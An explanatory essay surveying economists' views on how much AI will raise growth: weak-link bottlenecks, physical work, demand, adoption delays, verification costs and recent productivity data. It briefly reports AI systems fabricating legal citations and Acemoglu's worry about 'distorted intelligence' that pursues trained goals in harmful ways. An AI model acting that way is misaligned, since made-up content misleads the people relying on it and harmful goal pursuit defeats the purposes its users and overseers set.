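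The example overstates these multiples in some ways, since every task takes some resources and an accountant who loses their job may not make a good electrician. But it also leaves out any new machines and inventions that the remaining workers could use.

### Weak links in the American economy

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti of Stanford call essential tasks "weak links". Their 2026 paper, *Past Automation and Future A.I*, mostly uses a σ of 0.3. Software makes up about 2% of American GDP, and they calculate that doing all of its tasks infinitely well would raise GDP by at most 2% for any σ up to 0.5. They take cognitive work to be worth a third of GDP, and if AI did all of it infinitely well, GDP would rise by just under a fifth with a σ of 0.3.

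That figure assumes the displaced workers don't move to other tasks. If they all took up the remaining human tasks and did them equally well, the same equation would give a rise of about 48%. That is still far short of another Industrial Revolution, so an AI that works only at a computer would have to transform the economy indirectly, by inventing better machines for everything else.

The historical record also partly supports Jones and Tonetti. They estimate that machines did 33% of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, yet total factor productivity grew by only 1.2% a year. Machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. If businesses had stopped handing new tasks to machines in 1950, at least 87% of the productivity growth since then would have been lost, however much the existing machines improved.

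The weak point is how they measured automation. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool what share of tasks businesses had automated in each period, a step they themselves call "heroic". If automation was actually half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the 3.6-point gap shrinks to 0.1 points.

Jones and Tonetti then simulate the future. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry did, incomes approach infinity around 2060, but only if machines eventually take over every task. If people always have to do some tasks, growth eventually falls back to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, though the economy would first gain from automating all the others.

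Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, adds that weak links may slow AI's benefits but speed up its dangers. Someone who wants to do harm has to break only one link, for example by using AI to hack the financial system. Bottlenecks therefore give less reason to doubt a destructive transformation than a productive one.

### Restrepo's answer, and the trouble with physical work

Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on an advisory council for Anthropic, argues in *We Won't be Missed* (2025) that no bottleneck would depend on human labor forever. He assumes that AI can do every kind of work with some finite amount of computation, and that the supply of computing power keeps growing. He distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, such as crafts and hospitality, which does not.

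If only people grew food and AI did everything else, other output would grow while the harvest stayed the same, so the relative value of food would keep rising. At some point it would be worth diverting computing power to farming. The same reasoning applies to every bottleneck, so AI eventually does some of the work at each one, and the economy then grows as fast as its computing power. Wages stay positive and are higher on average than before AGI, but labour's share of income falls towards zero.

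The logic is good, but the conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that AI can do everything. Someone who doubts premise 3 has no reason to accept it. Restrepo deals with physical work in a few sentences by assuming that computers can control whatever machines they need.

Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, questions that assumption because perception and movement may take far more computation than reasoning. In Bara's version of the model, physical work stays human permanently only if no amount of computation can automate some essential task, or if computing power stops growing before there is enough of it. Otherwise, physical work is automated after a long delay. In a numerical example, AI takes over cognitive work after 11.5 years and physical work after about 92.

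The 92-year delay should not be taken literally. Bara puts the world's AI computing capacity in 2025 at 10²² operations a second, but the example uses 10²² a *year*. A year has about 32 million seconds, and correcting for this cuts the delay to about six years. The example also includes only about half a million workers. With a billion manual workers, the corrected delay would be about 44 years, not counting the time needed to build the robots.

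A task that no amount of computation could automate would be a more serious problem, because it would be a permanent bottleneck. Bara assumes such tasks exist, to represent limits such as energy and reaction time, but does not show that they do. Nurses and electricians already do the hardest physical jobs with brains that run on 20 watts. Robots are still bad at housework, but this looks like a hard engineering problem rather than an impossible one.

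### Acemoglu's 0.66%

Acemoglu's 2024 estimate, a productivity gain of at most 0.66% over ten years, is the best-known case for a small effect. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* breaks it down into four numbers:

- Tasks that AI could affect make up 20% of GDP.
- Companies could profitably automate 23% of those within the decade.
- AI would save 27% of the labour cost where they did.
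- Labour accounts for 53.5% of the value of the work.

Multiplying the four numbers gives 0.66%. According to MIT Sloan, the savings estimate comes from studies of AI in real workplaces, so it reflects the AI of the early 2020s. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put 60%, 50%, 40% and 57% into the same formula that year and got 6.8%, about ten times as much.

Neither result could show that transformative AI is impossible, because the formula is an approximation for small changes. Even if AI could do every task, automation were always profitable and the savings were 100%, the formula would give a gain of only 53.5%, so it is unsuitable for estimating what would happen if machines did all human work for free. It is a sensible way to estimate the effect of a modest technology over a decade, which is how Acemoglu used it.

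Acemoglu has hardly changed his estimate. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, reported in June that he expected about 0.55% over the next decade. But in an October debate with the economist Joshua Gans, collected in Gans (2026), *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, Acemoglu agreed that AI is "potentially very important and transformative". He worried that AI companies were building "distorted intelligence", which pursues the goals it was trained on in harmful ways and becomes more likely to malfunction as people demand more of it. Gans replied that an AI could be both distorted and superintelligent, and that confining AI to safe uses, which he understood Acemoglu to propose, would hold back experiments. If Acemoglu is right about the malfunctions, companies will not be able to trust AI with much essential work until someone builds a different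 kind.

### Whether people would want what AI makes

The Cambridge economist Diane Coyle thinks most studies of AI focus too much on supply. In *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026), she argues that growth comes from meeting people's needs, and that once a technology has met a need cheaply, it stops driving growth. In the mid-nineteenth century, people had to work about three hours to pay for an hour of comfortable reading light, but by the late twentieth century they had to work less than half a second. Yet electricity generation is only about 2% of the British economy, and printing is 0.5%. Coyle expects AI's share to shrink in the same way, while people spend more on relationships, trust and things made by hand.

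This is a good reason to expect that the AI industry will not make up most of GDP, but little reason to expect AI's effect to be small. Coyle also says that we wouldn't have today's economy without electricity. People want only so much light, but when it became cheap they spent the money they saved on other things, and total demand has kept up with a thirtyfold rise in output per person.

Demand could put a lasting limit on growth if people insisted on human work for most of what they buy. Restrepo doubts that they would, and asks whether anyone would deny sick children better medical care because a machine provided it. Probably few people would, but many might still want a human priest, teacher or football team. Measured growth could then be slow even if AI had cured most diseases. Such AI could still count as transformative, because transformative AI is defined by its effects on human life,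 not by GDP alone.

Coyle also discusses the Anthropic Institute's growth scenarios, in which GDP grows by 2.4%, 5.4% or 15.4% a year. She compares the highest with China's growth over a quarter of a century. The comparison is generous, because the scenario covers only the years to 2030 and doesn't show that such growth would last. Korinek and colleagues don't say that any of these scenarios will happen. In the highest-growth one, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. They also surveyed American adults, whose median answers fit the middle scenario.

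### AI as normal technology

Even useful inventions spread slowly, which is the central point of *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They separate inventing a method, building products with it and getting people to change how they work, and they expect the last step to take decades. For example, factory owners gained little when they first replaced a steam engine with one big electric motor. The large gains came around forty years after the first power stations, when owners had rebuilt their factories around many small motors.

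Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity as a normal technology, so "normal" here does not mean unimportant. In a July lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework holds unless something breaks with the past, such as AI that improves itself. He took that possibility seriously but denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

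Slow adoption can make a huge change look ordinary. A tenfold rise in output adds 12% a year if it takes twenty years, but only 2.3% a year if it takes a century. Output ends up ten times higher either way, and the agricultural revolution took much longer than a century. But a gain that slow may leave the growth rate unchanged, as computers seem to have done.

Some delays in medicine are hard to shorten. In September 2026, Insilico Medicine gave the first patient in a Phase 3 trial a dose of rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that the company found with AI. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well. Better drug design cannot make patients' lungs respond sooner. But roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail, so an AI that chose better candidates could get several times as many successful drugs from the same number of trials.

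Laboratory work limits other sciences too. EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* reports estimates by Ben Jones and co-authors of the gains if AI did all research work that requires no physical activity. Output could rise as much as fifteenfold in computer science and statistics, but only three- or fourfold in chemistry and biology.

Companies might also choose less ambitious research. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) presents a model in which automating research can at first encourage companies to combine ideas from distant fields. Past a certain point, though, rivals overtake each invention so quickly that companies may prefer small, safe improvements. Knowledge can still grow faster, because the small improvements come more often.

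### The cost of checking

Carl Benedikt Frey, an Oxford economist, expects AI to raise productivity less than computers did, because people have to check its work. Unlike a spreadsheet, a language model can make things up. In April 2026 the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell had to answer for made-up citations in a court filing, which the opposing lawyers had spotted. Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, calls the time spent on such checks a "verification tax".

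Suppose a report takes eight hours to write and two to check. If AI writes it instantly, a worker can finish five times as many reports. If the AI's mistakes are hard enough to find that checking takes six hours, she can finish only 1.7 times as many, and if checking takes ten hours, she gains nothing. Frey cites a study in which an AI assistant made customer support workers about 14% more productive, with the largest gains for beginners. He also cites a trial by METR in which experienced programmers took about 19% longer when they could use AI. That trial used tools from early 2025, which were much worse than today's.

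Checking AI's work should take less effort as AI makes fewer mistakes. Managers don't redo everything their employees do, and programs can already check proofs and test software. Some judgements are harder to automate. EconoTimes reports that when Ethan Mollick used Claude Fable 5.2 for large projects, its AI critics and fact-checkers found errors but did not judge whether the work was too long, repetitive or dull, so he had to do that himself. Frey warns that companies that stop training junior staff will eventually run out of people who can check anything. He recommends audit trails, sources for claims and clear standards of care, which take years to set up but are possible.

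### What the figures show so far

Bottlenecks are already visible in software, where AI has been most useful. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180%, but releases of finished software by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. Somebody still has to decide what to build, test it and persuade people to use it, and some of the extra code may not have been worth writing.

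The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour across the whole American economy was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, a growth rate at the low end of its range over the past two years. In March, Imas wrote in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that revised figures were showing signs of a gain from AI, and that the Harvard economist Jason Furman agreed. By November, according to EconoTimes, Furman saw early evidence of a small gain but called it debatable.

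These figures are evidence against the claim that AI has already transformed the economy. They are weak evidence about later decades, since steam also contributed very little to British growth at first. The software result is more useful because it suggests that making one step nearly effortless achieves little until the neighbouring steps improve too.

### Permanent limits and delays

Most of these obstacles could in theory last forever, but only under conditions that nobody has shown to hold.

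| Obstacle | What would make it permanent | What could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that only people can do | A large part of essential work is beyond every machine at any affordable cost | More capable AI and robots |
| Demand for human work | People always want to spend most of their income on it | A change in tastes |
| Checking | AI never becomes reliable enough to trust without a full check | Fewer errors, automatic tests, insurance |
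| Trials and experiments | Each discovery always needs as many slow tests as it does now | Better choice of what to test |
| Adoption | Companies never reorganise, or governments ban AI from essential work for good | Time, competition, new laws |

The obstacles in the top two rows are the most serious. If machines could never do a third of essential work, output would rise only about ninefold, even if AI did the rest for free and every worker moved to that third. This assumes σ is 0.5. A lasting preference for human work could limit GDP in a similar way, though not necessarily health or scientific knowledge. The other three obstacles look much more like delays.

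Economists who doubt that growth will explode soon often accept that it could. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, write that nothing in standard growth theory keeps growth in single digits. They think growth above 10% in the next ten to fifteen years would need several unlikely things at once, including fast automation across the whole economy and buyers for all the output, and they consider 4 to 5% a year a much more reasonable baseline for that period. They have bet that American GDP per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033, but they make no claim about 2080 or 2100. At 4.7% a year, incomes double in fifteen years. If that pace somehow lasted for 75 years, they would rise about thirtyfold, as much as world output per person rose in the two centuries after 1800.
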